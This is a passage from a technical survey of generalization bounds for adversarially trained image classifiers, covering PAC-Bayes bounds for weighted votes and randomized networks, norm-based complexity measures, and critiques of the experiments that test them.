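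| 0.3 | 59.36% | 54.24% | 5.12 | 46.5% |
| 0.4 | 58.41% | 52.92% | 5.49 | 46.7% |

At a weight of 0.1, most of the reduction in the gap comes from better test accuracy. At 0.3, the gap is smallest, but accuracy under AutoAttack is lower than without the penalty. At weights of 0.1 and above, accuracy under AutoAttack rises less than accuracy under PGD, or falls, which suggests that part of the PGD improvement comes from making PGD less effective.

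Results vary in other experiments. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, PGD accuracy under a Euclidean attack rose from 66.76% to 76.19%. For a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 whose training already included two stronger methods, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, PGD accuracy rose from 59.67% to 61.12%, but AutoAttack accuracy fell from 56.2% to 55.9%.

Jin and colleagues measure the estimated correlations, which decrease when the penalty is applied, as intended, but they do not compute the bound for any of these networks. The experiments therefore support S2O as a regularizer, but a lower estimated correlation does not by itself reduce the best available PAC-Bayes bound, because that bound can use independent noise whatever the weights are.

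## PAC-Bayes bounds for randomized classifiers and majority votes

The norm-based bounds for deep networks exceed 1 even for a small MNIST network. Two groups have proved robust PAC-Bayes bounds that fall below 1 by changing what the bound covers. *A PAC-Bayes Analysis of Adversarial Robustness* (Viallard, Vidot et al., 2021) bounds the error of a weighted vote under randomly drawn perturbations. *Non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds for Models under Adversarial Corruptions* (Mustafa, Liznerski et al., 2023) bounds the error under the strongest attack, but for a network with random weights.

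The product of spectral norms enters the bound of Xiao and colleagues only when they go from a random predictor to a fixed network. A bound for the random predictor doesn't require that step and depends only on the predictor's average training error, which we can measure.

### A weighted vote under averaged attacks

Viallard and colleagues consider two classes with labels $\pm1$ and a set of voters $h$, each of which maps an input to a number between $-1$ and 1. A prior $P$ gives the voters weights before training, and a posterior $Q$ gives them weights afterwards. The classifier is

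$$H_Q(x)=\mathrm{sign}\,\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\,h(x).$$

For example, if three voters have weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and output 0.4, −1 and 0.2, the weighted average is −0.06. The vote is then −1, although two of the three outputs are positive.

Finding the worst input for such a vote is intractable, so they draw perturbed inputs from a distribution that may depend on the example. The averaged risk $R^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is the probability that the vote errs on one such input. The averaged-max risk $R^{\max}_k$ is the probability that it errs on at least one of $k$ independent draws. If all draws stay inside the perturbation set,

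$$R^{\mathrm{avg}}\le R^{\max}_k\le R^{\mathrm{rob}}.$$

The differences can be large. If a vote errs on 0.1% of the perturbed inputs around every example, its averaged risk is 0.001 and its averaged-max risk for $k=100$ is about 0.095, but its robust error rate is 1. Uniform noise approximates an attacker especially poorly in high dimensions. For a linear classifier on 784 pixels and an input whose distance from the decision boundary is half the attack radius, an attacker can always cause an error, but a point drawn uniformly from the Euclidean ball does so with probability below $10^{-48}$.

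Viallard and colleagues limit the difference by proving that $R^{\mathrm{rob}}-R^{\mathrm{avg}}$ is at most the total variation distance between the distribution of worst-case inputs and that of randomly perturbed inputs. If the random perturbations never produce a worst-case input, this distance is 1 and the inequality gives no information. (The formula they print for the distance gives ½ in this case, so it is valid only when random perturbations can reach every worst-case input.)

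For the bound, they replace the error of the vote with the voters' average loss $\frac12(1-y\,h(x'))$. Let $\bar R$ be the expected value of this loss on new perturbed inputs and $\bar R_n$ its average over $k$ perturbed copies of each of $n$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every posterior satisfies

$$R^{\mathrm{avg}}(H_Q)\le2\bar R\le2\left(\bar R_n+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{n+1}\delta}{2n}}\right).$$

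The factor of 2 arises because a majority vote can be wrong only if the average loss of its voters is at least ½. The number of copies $k$ does not appear in the square root, because perturbed copies of one image depend on each other and so count as a single example.

Two PAC-Bayes bounds apply to the averaged-max risk. The first evaluates each voter on the perturbed copy of the input that is worst for that voter. The second uses the copy that is worst for the whole vote and adds a penalty for disagreement among voters about which copy is worst. The penalty is zero if all voters share the same worst copy, and 0.99 if 100 copies are equally likely to be the worst for a randomly chosen voter.

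### Experiments with decision trees

Viallard and colleagues tested the bounds on six two-class tasks from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing photographs. The voters were decision trees that send an input left or right at each node with learned probabilities and output the expected label. The researchers learned the trees and the prior on about 7,000 images, then chose the posterior by minimizing the bound on another 5,000.

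They created the perturbations by attacking the prior vote with PGD or IFGSM, which repeats FGSM in small steps. They then made 100 copies of each attacked image and added uniform noise between −0.01 and 0.01 to each pixel. The copies therefore lie close together, typically at a Euclidean distance of about 0.16 from the attacked image, compared with an attack radius of 1.

The table shows results for the averaged risk under Euclidean attacks, using only the sign of each tree's output. "Plain attack" means PGD or IFGSM without the added noise.

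| MNIST task | Training defence | Attack | Averaged risk, test | Bound | Error under plain attack, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 vs 7 | None | PGD | 26.3% | 57.7% | 24.5% |
| 1 vs 7 | PGD | PGD | 2.1% | 6.5% | 2.8% |
| 4 vs 9 | None | PGD | 52.0% | 105.9% | 63.2% |
| 4 vs 9 | PGD | PGD | 11.1% | 36.0% | 14.8% |
| 4 vs 9 | None | IFGSM | 15.7% | 38.7% | 44.7% |

Adversarial training lowers both the risk and the bound. For the defended 1 vs 7 vote, the averaged-max risk against PGD is 2.5%, with bounds of 13.7% and 14.3%. When the trees' full outputs replace their signs, the second bound rises to 138.9%, almost entirely because of the disagreement penalty.

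The theorem of Viallard and colleagues covers only the averaged risk, so it still holds when the ordinary robust risk exceeds the bound. This happens in the last row of the table, where plain IFGSM causes errors on 44.7% of the test images and the bound is 38.7%. The result contradicts their conclusion that the bounds also give guarantees on the ordinary robust risk.

The guarantee also covers only attacks on the prior vote, not attacks on the final one. The distribution of perturbations must be fixed independently of the 5,000 images used for the bound, apart from a small correction for choosing among 20 candidate priors, and the posterior that defines the final vote depends on those images.

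### A random network against the strongest attack

Mustafa and colleagues study a network that draws its weights $W$ from $Q$ for each prediction. They bound the error rate

$$\mathbb E_{W\sim Q}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\max_{\|x'-x\|_2<\varepsilon}\mathbf 1\big[g_W(x')\ne y\big],$$

where $g_W$ is a classifier built from the network with weights $W$. The maximum is inside the average over $W$, so the attacker knows the drawn weights before choosing $x'$. The bound also covers an attacker who must choose first, because the maximum of an average is never larger than the average of the maxima.

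*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Risk in Stochastic Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Liznerski and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of this work, shows that adding zero-mean noise to the weights of a linear classifier increases the average amount by which an attacker can lower the score. For a weight vector of length 1 in 784 dimensions, noise of standard deviation 0.1 per weight raises the typical length to about 3, which triples the effect of a Euclidean attack.

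They counter this with randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier $g_W(x)$ returns the class that the network predicts most often when Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to $x$. Suppose this class has probability at least $p>\frac12$. A 2019 theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter then guarantees that $g_W$ gives the same answer at every input closer to $x$ than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

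where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With $\sigma=0.5$, a certified radius of 1 requires $\Phi^{-1}(p)=2$, so the network has to predict the same class on 97.7% of the noisy copies. The theorem holds whatever the weights are and needs no bound on their norms.

Next they define a loss that is 1 if $g_W(x)$ is wrong or its certified radius is below $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. This loss is never smaller than the robust loss of $g_W$, and sampling can estimate it without a search for the worst input. Let $\hat R$ be its average over the training data and the random weights. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the robust error rate of the random network is at most

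$$\mathrm{kl}^{-1}\left(\hat R,\ \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}\delta}n\right).$$

Here $\mathrm{kl}^{-1}(a,c)$ is the largest error rate $b$ for which the divergence $a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$ is at most $c$. This value cannot exceed 1, so a useful bound must be clearly below 1.

The experiments used a convolutional network with 4.8 million weights on MNIST and one with 41 million on CIFAR-10. Both were trained against Euclidean attacks of radius 1, with $\sigma=0.5$. Mustafa and colleagues plot the bounds for radii from 0 to about 1.4 and report non-vacuous bounds on both datasets. The 2024 experiments also compared the bounds with certified error rates on held-out images, and the bounds were only slightly higher.

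To compute the certificates, the algorithm draws 300 sets of weights for each image and evaluates each set on 10,100 noisy copies of that image. This takes about 45 billion network evaluations for the 15,000 CIFAR-10 images not used to learn the prior.

The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. Even if all 10,000 copies receive the same class, the exact 99.9% lower confidence limit for $p$ is only 0.9993, which gives a radius of about 1.6 for $\sigma=0.5$ and 0.8 for $\sigma=0.25$. In the experiments with $\sigma=0.25$, the bounds improved for weak attacks but collapsed at radii of 0.7 and above. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of $8/255$ on CIFAR-10 can have a Euclidean length of 1.74, so these certificates do not cover it.

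The bounds also need a correction for using only 300 draws of the weights. The 2023 paper and the main text of the 2024 paper divide a logarithm in this correction by the number of training examples, but they should divide it by the number of draws, as the 2024 appendix does. At a measured error of 30% and a failure probability of 0.01, the correct version raises the estimate to 39%, while dividing by 15,000 examples raises it to only 31%. The plotted curves are valid bounds only if they use the correct version.

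### Learning the prior from part of the data

The KL term is small only if the posterior stays close to the prior. Mustafa and colleagues therefore learn the centre of the prior on 50% of the MNIST training data and 70% of the CIFAR-10 training data. They use the remaining images to train the posterior and compute the bound. This is valid because the theorem only requires the prior to be independent of those remaining images.

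Suppose the prior and posterior are Gaussians with variance $s^2=0.03$ per weight, the prior variance in the MNIST experiments. If their centres are a distance $D$ apart, the divergence is $D^2/(2s^2)$. Suppose also that training moves the weights a distance of 40 from a random starting point, but only 2 from a prior learned on half the data, and that the measured error is 10% and $\delta=0.01$.

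| | Prior at the random start | Prior learned on half the data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples left for the bound | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| KL divergence | 26,667 | 67 |
| KL divergence per example | 0.444 | 0.0022 |
| Bound on the error rate | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Learning the prior halves the number of examples available for the bound, but it reduces the divergence by a factor of 400.

On MNIST, a learned prior greatly reduced the difference between the bound and the training error. On CIFAR-10, networks with a random prior did no better than guessing, and leaving the KL term out of the training objective lowered the training error but made the bound vacuous.

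A PAC-Bayes bound explains generalization less well when its prior is learned from data. Picard-Weibel (2025) points out in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that a prior learned on the first part of the data must itself generalize to the second part, and the bound does not explain why it does.

In the extreme case, the posterior equals the prior, so the divergence is zero and the remaining data serve as an ordinary test set. With 15,000 images and $\delta=0.01$, the bound then exceeds the measured error by less than 0.02, however large the network is. Mustafa and colleagues take the similar gaps for their two networks as evidence that the divergence measures complexity better than the number of weights does. But the divergence measures only how far the weights move after the prior is learned, so it can be small for a large network even if including the earlier training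 would make it large.

### A different predictor and no formula in the norms

| Bound | Predictor | Attacker | What one measures on the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | One fixed network | Strongest attack within the radius | Share of examples with robust margin at most $\gamma$ |
| Viallard and colleagues | Weighted vote | Random perturbations near an attack on the prior vote | Voters' average loss on those perturbations |
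| Mustafa and colleagues | Smoothed network with random weights | Strongest Euclidean attack, with the weights known | Share of examples misclassified or not certified at radius $\varepsilon$ |

The bound for the random network does not apply to the network at the centre of the posterior, which engineers would normally deploy. It does give a weaker guarantee for a majority vote over all weight draws. If that vote errs at some allowed input, at least half of the draws err there, so those draws have a robust loss of 1. The vote's robust error rate is therefore at most twice that of the random network, so a bound of 0.3 becomes 0.6.

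The divergence still contains a norm, the distance between the trained weights and the centre of the prior. Here one chooses the noise level and measures the resulting error instead of deriving a formula for how much noise the network tolerates. This usually allows much more noise than the norm-based proof does. One can use the resulting number to certify a particular random network, but not to predict how the generalization gap changes with depth, width or the size of the weights.

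### Later bounds for robust and smoothed predictors

For linear regression, the worst-case squared error has an exact formula, so no smoothing or sampled attack is needed. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) defines a robust posterior as the distribution over weights that minimizes a variational training objective with the adversarial loss. It derives PAC-Bayes certificates for this posterior and for the ordinary Bayesian posterior, under both standard and adversarial loss.

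Jin, Yi and Huang (2025), in *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier*, combine a vote over random weights with noise in the inputs. They require that, with probability at least one half, the noise changes no score by $\gamma/8$ or more. This requirement brings the spectral norms back into the bound, and they also appear in the certified radius. The radius may differ between examples, so the theorem does not guarantee robustness at a radius chosen in advance and can hold for a classifier whose certified radii are tiny.

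The result motivates a penalty on the spectral norms during training. When a layer receives spherical Gaussian noise, the correlation between two units' outputs before the ReLU equals the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors. A matrix whose rows are two identical vectors of length 1 has spectral norm $\sqrt2$, compared with 1 if the rows are perpendicular. Penalizing the correlations therefore discourages one cause of large spectral norms, and in the reported experiments it improved certified robustness with little extra computation.

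*Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jin, Huang and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error rate of a smoothed classifier on its worst class. The bound applies to unattacked inputs, and robustness comes from a separate certificate for each input. The bound's main term is a constant times the largest eigenvalue of the confusion matrix, whose off-diagonal entries give how often the classifier mistakes one class for another. The complexity term again contains the product of spectral norms.

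The theorem fails as stated, because the eigenvalue can miss errors that go in only one direction. Suppose a classifier mistakes 40% of class 2 for class 1 but never errs on class 1. The confusion matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},$$

and both of its eigenvalues are zero, although the worst-class error is 40%. More data shrinks the complexity term towards zero without changing this. Using the matrix's spectral norm in place of the eigenvalue repairs the bound, with a constant of $\sqrt{K-1}$ for $K$ classes. Even then, the sample size in the complexity term is roughly the number of examples in the smallest class divided by $K$. For CIFAR-10 this is about 490 instead of 50,000, which makes the term about ten times larger.

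## What the bounds say about trained networks

The weight norms and input lengths in these bounds are easy to compute for a trained network, and an attack gives an estimate of its robust margins. In their 2023 PAC-Bayes paper, Xiao and colleagues evaluated the standard bound and their own robust bound for VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional image classifier. They trained it with and without attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

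| Dataset and training | Measured gap | Bound on the gap | Bound divided by gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 1.13% | $1.33\times10^4$ | $1.2\times10^6$ |
| MNIST, adversarial | 9.67% | $3.23\times10^4$ | $3.3\times10^5$ |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 9.21% | $1.34\times10^9$ | $1.5\times10^{10}$ |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 51.41% | $5.97\times10^{10}$ | $1.2\times10^{11}$ |
| CIFAR-100, standard | 23.61% | $3.41\times10^{11}$ | $1.4\times10^{12}$ |
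| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 78.82% | $1.66\times10^{13}$ | $2.1\times10^{13}$ |

The "standard" rows give the ordinary gap of a normally trained network, and the "adversarial" rows give the robust gap of an adversarially trained one. All six bounds are vacuous. They shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, so bringing the robust CIFAR-10 bound down to 1 would take about $1.8\times10^{26}$ training images with the same weights and margins.

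On CIFAR-10 the robust bound is 44.6 times the standard one, and very little of this comes from the factor $(B+\varepsilon)/B$. The paper does not state which $B$ and $\varepsilon$ it used, but even an attack with the same norm as the largest image would only double the bound. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$, the paper's rule for $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives a factor of 1.03, so the weights and margins account for the remaining factor of about 43. Because the bound multiplies 19 spectral norms together, a 22% increase in each would be enough to produce that factor.

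Xiao and colleagues infer that the larger spectral complexity of adversarially trained networks "likely contributes" to their larger gap. The table gives this some support, since the larger bound goes with the larger gap in 13 of the 15 pairs of rows. But the bounds are not proportional to the gaps. From MNIST to CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, the ratio of the robust bound to the standard bound rises from 2.4 to 45 to 49, while the ratio of the gaps falls from 8.6 to 5.6 to 3.3. The robust gap on MNIST and the standard gap on CIFAR-10 are nearly equal, yet their bounds differ by a factor of about 41,000.

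### The study of 88 networks

In their June 2026 journal paper, Xiao and colleagues test the same idea on 88 VGG networks with 11 to 19 layers, each trained on 10,000 to 50,000 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They trained the networks adversarially with PGD, using an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $8/255$ and a step size of $2/255$. The attack took 20 steps in training and 40 in testing. Most runs used a weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) of $5\times10^{-4}$, which they had found best for robust accuracy.

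The paper reports four generalization gaps for VGG-19 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Evaluation | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Unmodified images | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Standard | PGD | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Unmodified images | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | PGD | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The zero in the second row means the attack succeeds on every image. The third row shows that adversarial training also widens the gap on unmodified images, so the attack at test time is not the only source of the difference.

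For each network, Xiao and colleagues computed

$$\mathcal W=\frac{\prod_j\|W_j\|_F}{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the 5th percentile of the training margins. For adversarially trained networks, they measured the margins on PGD examples. They report a larger $\mathcal W$ for adversarial than for standard training across the VGG architectures and on both datasets. Margins were smaller under adversarial training, but the weights made most of the difference. Using the 1st or 3rd percentile, or replacing the Frobenius norm with the largest $\ell_1$ norm of a row, did not change the direction of the result. The CIFAR-100 comparison says less about generalization, because the adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 reached only about 20% robust test accuracy even with all 50,000 images.

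### Treating upper bounds as if they were proportional to the gaps

To explain the four gaps, Xiao and colleagues write each one as proportional to $\mathcal C\mathcal W$. Here $\mathcal C$ collects the factors that do not depend on training:

$$\mathcal C_{\mathrm{std}}=\frac{B\sqrt L}{\sqrt n},\qquad\mathcal C_{\mathrm{adv}}=\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,h\sqrt{L\ln L}}{\sqrt n}.$$

The first comes from the peeling bound of Golowich and colleagues and the second from the cover of the weights. On this reading, the larger $\mathcal W$ explains the rise from 10.45% to 26.34%, and the larger $\mathcal C$ explains the further rise to 58.90%.

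The theorems give only upper bounds, so they do not imply proportionality, and the measurements contradict it. The paper defines $h$ to include the input dimension, so $h\ge3072$ on CIFAR-10, and $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{adv}}/\mathcal C_{\mathrm{std}}$ is above 5,000 for a 19-layer network, while the gap it is supposed to explain grows by a factor of 2.2. Proportionality would also give the normally trained network a robust gap of about 23%, but the measured gap is zero. Xiao and colleagues reasonably set this case aside as degenerate, but it shows that a very large $\mathcal C\mathcal W$ is compatible with no gap.

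Most of the difference between $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{std}}$ and $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ arises because the two constants come from different proofs. With no attacker ($\varepsilon=0$), the weight cover gives a standard bound with the same factor $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$, and $\mathcal C_{\mathrm{adv}}$ exceeds the constant in that bound by only the few percent due to $\varepsilon$. The 2026 paper calls the larger constant "unavoidable", while the 2023 paper, which shares three of its authors, attributes such extra terms to the mathematics. The 2023 reading is safer because nobody has proved that the factor $h\sqrt{L\ln L}$ is necessary.

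How much $\mathcal W$ matters also depends on the choice of bound. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the paper gives $\mathcal W=1.90\times10^{12}$ after standard training and at least $6.01\times10^{12}$ after adversarial training, which is at least 3.2 times as large. For the ramp loss, however, the same cover gives a smaller bound in which the norms appear only inside a logarithm. With about 15 million weights and 50,000 images, this bound is about 2,600 for both values of $\mathcal W$. The two results differ by roughly 1.5%, so the bound barely reflects the difference in norms that is supposed to explain the gap.

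Weight norms may still be relevant. Xiao and colleagues plausibly suggest that networks with small norms may be unable to fit attacked training images, so training moves to solutions with large norms, which generalize badly. They say larger experiments are needed to confirm this. The data fit another explanation equally well, in which attacked images are harder to learn and this difficulty raises both the norms and the generalization gap, without one causing the other.

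### Changing the norms with weight decay

Weight decay comes closer to a causal test because it changes the norms directly. Adversarially trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks had smaller norm products and smaller robust gaps with weight decay than without it, but the gaps differed far less than the norm products. Across all sample sizes, with and without weight decay, the plotted gaps lie roughly between 58% and 70%, while the norm products span about three orders of magnitude for VGG-16 and five for VGG-19.

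Xiao and colleagues then raised the weight decay for VGG-16 from $1\times10^{-3}$ to $9\times10^{-3}$, and the training error rose. The smallest positive $\mathcal W$ was $6.01\times10^{12}$, at a weight decay of $4\times10^{-3}$, still above the value for standard training. From $6\times10^{-3}$ on, the 5th percentile of the margins was negative, so $\mathcal W$ was also negative and no longer meaningful. At $9\times10^{-3}$, training and test error were both 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes.

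The gap is smallest where the network has learned nothing, since 90% error on both the training and test sets gives a gap of zero. The paper instead places the smallest gap at intermediate values of weight decay, between about $3\times10^{-3}$ and $7\times10^{-3}$. Part of the reduction in the gap at lower values may also come from poorer fitting, since higher training error leaves less room for test error to exceed it. A test of the norms' own effect would compare networks with different norms and the same robust training error.

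The spectral normalization experiments of Farnia and colleagues are better evidence that norms matter. Limiting spectral norms raised test accuracy under attack, and a fall in training accuracy cannot explain that gain. The experiments support limiting these norms during training, but not any particular formula for the generalization gap.

### Tests on more varied robust networks

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, compared 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them adversarially trained, instead of comparing standard with adversarial training, which changes many things at once. They varied eight settings, including architecture, training method, batch size, data augmentation and early stopping. For each candidate measure, they computed Kendall's rank correlation with the robust gap under a 10-step PGD attack. The correlation is the share of pairs of networks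 that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Measure on the training set | All networks | Same architecture | Similar training loss under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | −0.13 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Path norm | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Average cross-entropy under PGD | −0.78 | −0.78 | −0.12 |

(The path norm adds up, over all paths from input to output, the products of the squared weights.)

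The product of spectral norms, which appears in the PAC-Bayes bound and several of the covering bounds, has almost no relation to the gap. The product of Frobenius norms does better among networks with the same architecture, where its correlation with the gap is 0.37, so it orders just over two thirds of the pairs correctly. Kim and colleagues read this as consistent with theory. It makes sense to compare networks with the same architecture, because the product has more factors in a deeper network.

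A network's fit to the attacked training images predicts the gap far better than any norm does. When Kim and colleagues grouped networks by their training loss under PGD, the correlation for Frobenius norms was only 0.11. These groups mix architectures, so the fairer comparison is with the 0.18 for all networks. The drop is modest, but it suggests that large norms partly reflect a close fit to the training set, a confounder that the weight decay experiment does not rule out. Among published robust models of the same architecture in RobustBench, a public collection, the average correlation for Frobenius norms was 0.12 on CIFAR-10 and 0.30 on CIFAR-100, with standard deviations at least as large as the averages.

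Random labels provide a harder test. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. Ordinary PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES, which fits the unmodified images and penalizes changes in the prediction under attack, reached nearly 100% accuracy on attacked training images. No classifier can predict random labels on new images better than chance, so this network has a robust gap of about 90 points. A measure that explains generalization should therefore be larger for it than for a network trained on true labels.

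Dong and colleagues found that norm-based complexity can be smaller for adversarially trained networks when the labels are random than when they are true. This held for both the product of spectral norms divided by the margin and the sum of the layers' $\ell_1$ norms divided by the margin. Bartlett and colleagues had found the opposite for AlexNet without an attacker, where random labels led to visibly smaller normalized margins. The networks of Dong and colleagues also differed in their regularization, so their plot does not isolate the effect of the labels. It does show that, among robust networks, a lower norm-based complexity does not guarantee a smaller generalization gap.

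### Criticisms from ordinary training

Work on networks trained without attacks had already raised similar doubts. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019), by Jiang and colleagues, compared 40 complexity measures. Many norm-based measures performed poorly, and some fell as the generalization gap grew, particularly when the training procedure was noisy. Measures based on how sharply the loss rises around the trained weights did better. The paper also warns that a correlation between a measure and the gap need not be causal.

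A follow-up, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), objected to that study's use of averages. A measure with a good average can still consistently get the order wrong in some settings, whereas a theory of generalization should hold in every setting. After 1.6 million ranking evaluations of 24 measures, the paper concluded that "No measure is robust", although some did well in 90% of settings on SVHN. Kim and colleagues make a related point about robust networks, whose gaps depend so strongly on the training setup that averaging over setups can hide a relation that holds within one of them. This partly defends norm-based measures, because a low overall correlation does not show that they fail in every setup.

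Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, changing one training setting at a time. With stochastic gradient descent and momentum, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell as the training set grew. Switching to the Adam optimizer at the same learning rate reduced the norm to around 0.1 and made it fluctuate. Lowering Adam's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.001 brought the norm back to between $10^5$ and $10^6$, and it then fell by four orders of magnitude with more data. The test error barely changed between the three setups.

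Part of this instability comes from symmetry. In a network with normalization layers, doubling the weights in front of such a layer often leaves every output unchanged, because the layer divides the factor out, but it still doubles the product of norms. Zhang and Louis construct two training schedules for such networks that yield the same predictor at every step, even though the weights grow by orders of magnitude in one of them. They recommend measures that depend on the function a network computes rather than on its weights, such as a PAC-Bayes bound based on how likely random weights are to fit the training data. In their experiments, this bound is below 1 and orders MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly. But the bound ignores the training procedure almost entirely, so it could not explain a difference between standard and adversarial training that arises from that procedure.

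Zhang and Louis cite Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) for bounds that fail to track the error. Nagarajan and Kolter also raise a more basic objection, which applies to every bound that must hold for a whole class of networks at once, whatever norm defines the class. A linear example similar to theirs shows the problem.

Suppose each input has one informative coordinate $ys$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, and a Gaussian noise vector $z$ of length about 1 in $D$ dimensions. The learner sums the $n$ training examples, each multiplied by its label, to get $w=\sum_iy_ix_i$. Set $s^2=1/(2n)$ and $D=100n$. The signed score of a new example has a mean of about $0.5$ and a standard deviation of $0.1$, so the error rate on new data is below one in a million.

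Reversing the noise vector of every training example gives a dataset that is exactly as likely as the original, but the score of each reversed example is about $0.5-1=-0.5$, so $w$ gets nearly all of them wrong. Therefore, for every typical training set, the classifier that the learner would have produced from the reversed data has an error of almost 1 on that training set and almost 0 on new data. Rademacher complexity limits the gap between training and test error in both directions, so any class that contains the learner's typical outputs must have a complexity of about $\frac12$ or more. The bound is then vacuous because it contains twice the complexity.

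A useful guarantee for $w$ is still possible in this example. Deleting the noise part of $w$ leaves a classifier that uses only the informative coordinate and is always right, and $w$ agrees with it on almost all new inputs. A proof can bound the error of the simpler classifier and then the rate at which the two disagree. The objection therefore applies to bounds that use one complexity term for all possible outputs of the learner, as the Rademacher and covering-number bounds for adversarially trained networks do. It is not known whether real robust networks resemble the example.

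### Attacked and certified training loss

The experiments above measure the robust training loss with PGD, which can only underestimate it. Xiao and colleagues say that even AutoAttack gives a lower estimate of the robust error.

The underestimate can be large. On CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 that Dong and colleagues trained against PGD had a test accuracy of 52.64% under 10-step PGD, 51.22% under 1,000-step PGD and 47.74% under AutoAttack. For a TRADES network on SVHN, accuracy fell from 59.50% under 10-step PGD to 40.36% under AutoAttack. These are test accuracies, but the same can happen on training images, and a network trained against one attack for many epochs may look especially good under that attack.

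A guarantee needs a training loss that is certain to be high enough. A verifier provides one by proving, for individual images, that no allowed perturbation changes the prediction. Interval bound propagation is one such method. Every image that the verifier cannot certify counts as an error:

$$R_n^{\mathrm{PGD}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{rob}}(f)\le R_n^{\mathrm{cert}}(f).$$

Suppose PGD finds an error on 200 of 1,000 training images and a verifier certifies 650 others as robust. The remaining 150 are undecided, so the robust training error lies between 20% and 35%. With a complexity term of 5 points, the theorem guarantees a robust error of at most 40% on new data. Using the PGD error of 20% instead would give a bound of 25%, which may be false.

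The same problem affects $\gamma$. The margin at a PGD point is at least the true robust margin, so the 5th percentile of the PGD margins may be too large, and dividing by it would then make the complexity term too small. If the 5th percentile of the true robust margins were 1 instead of 5, the term would be five times larger. If more than 5% of the training images had a negative robust margin that PGD missed, no positive $\gamma$ would keep the training term at 5%.

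A measured gap can be larger or smaller than the true robust gap, because it is the difference between two underestimated errors. If the true robust error is 30% on training data and 60% on test data, the true gap is 30 points. An attack that yields errors of 20% and 55% gives a measured gap of 35 points, while one that yields 29% and 45% gives 16. The VGG-19 gaps of 51.41% and 58.90% were measured under PGD, so they may be above or below the true robust gaps.

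Certifying the training loss would make no practical difference to the VGG bounds, because it would correct the loss by at most 1, while the complexity term is $10^{10}$. Certification matters once the complexity term is below 1, as in the bounds for networks with random weights, and Mustafa and colleagues use a certified training loss for those bounds.
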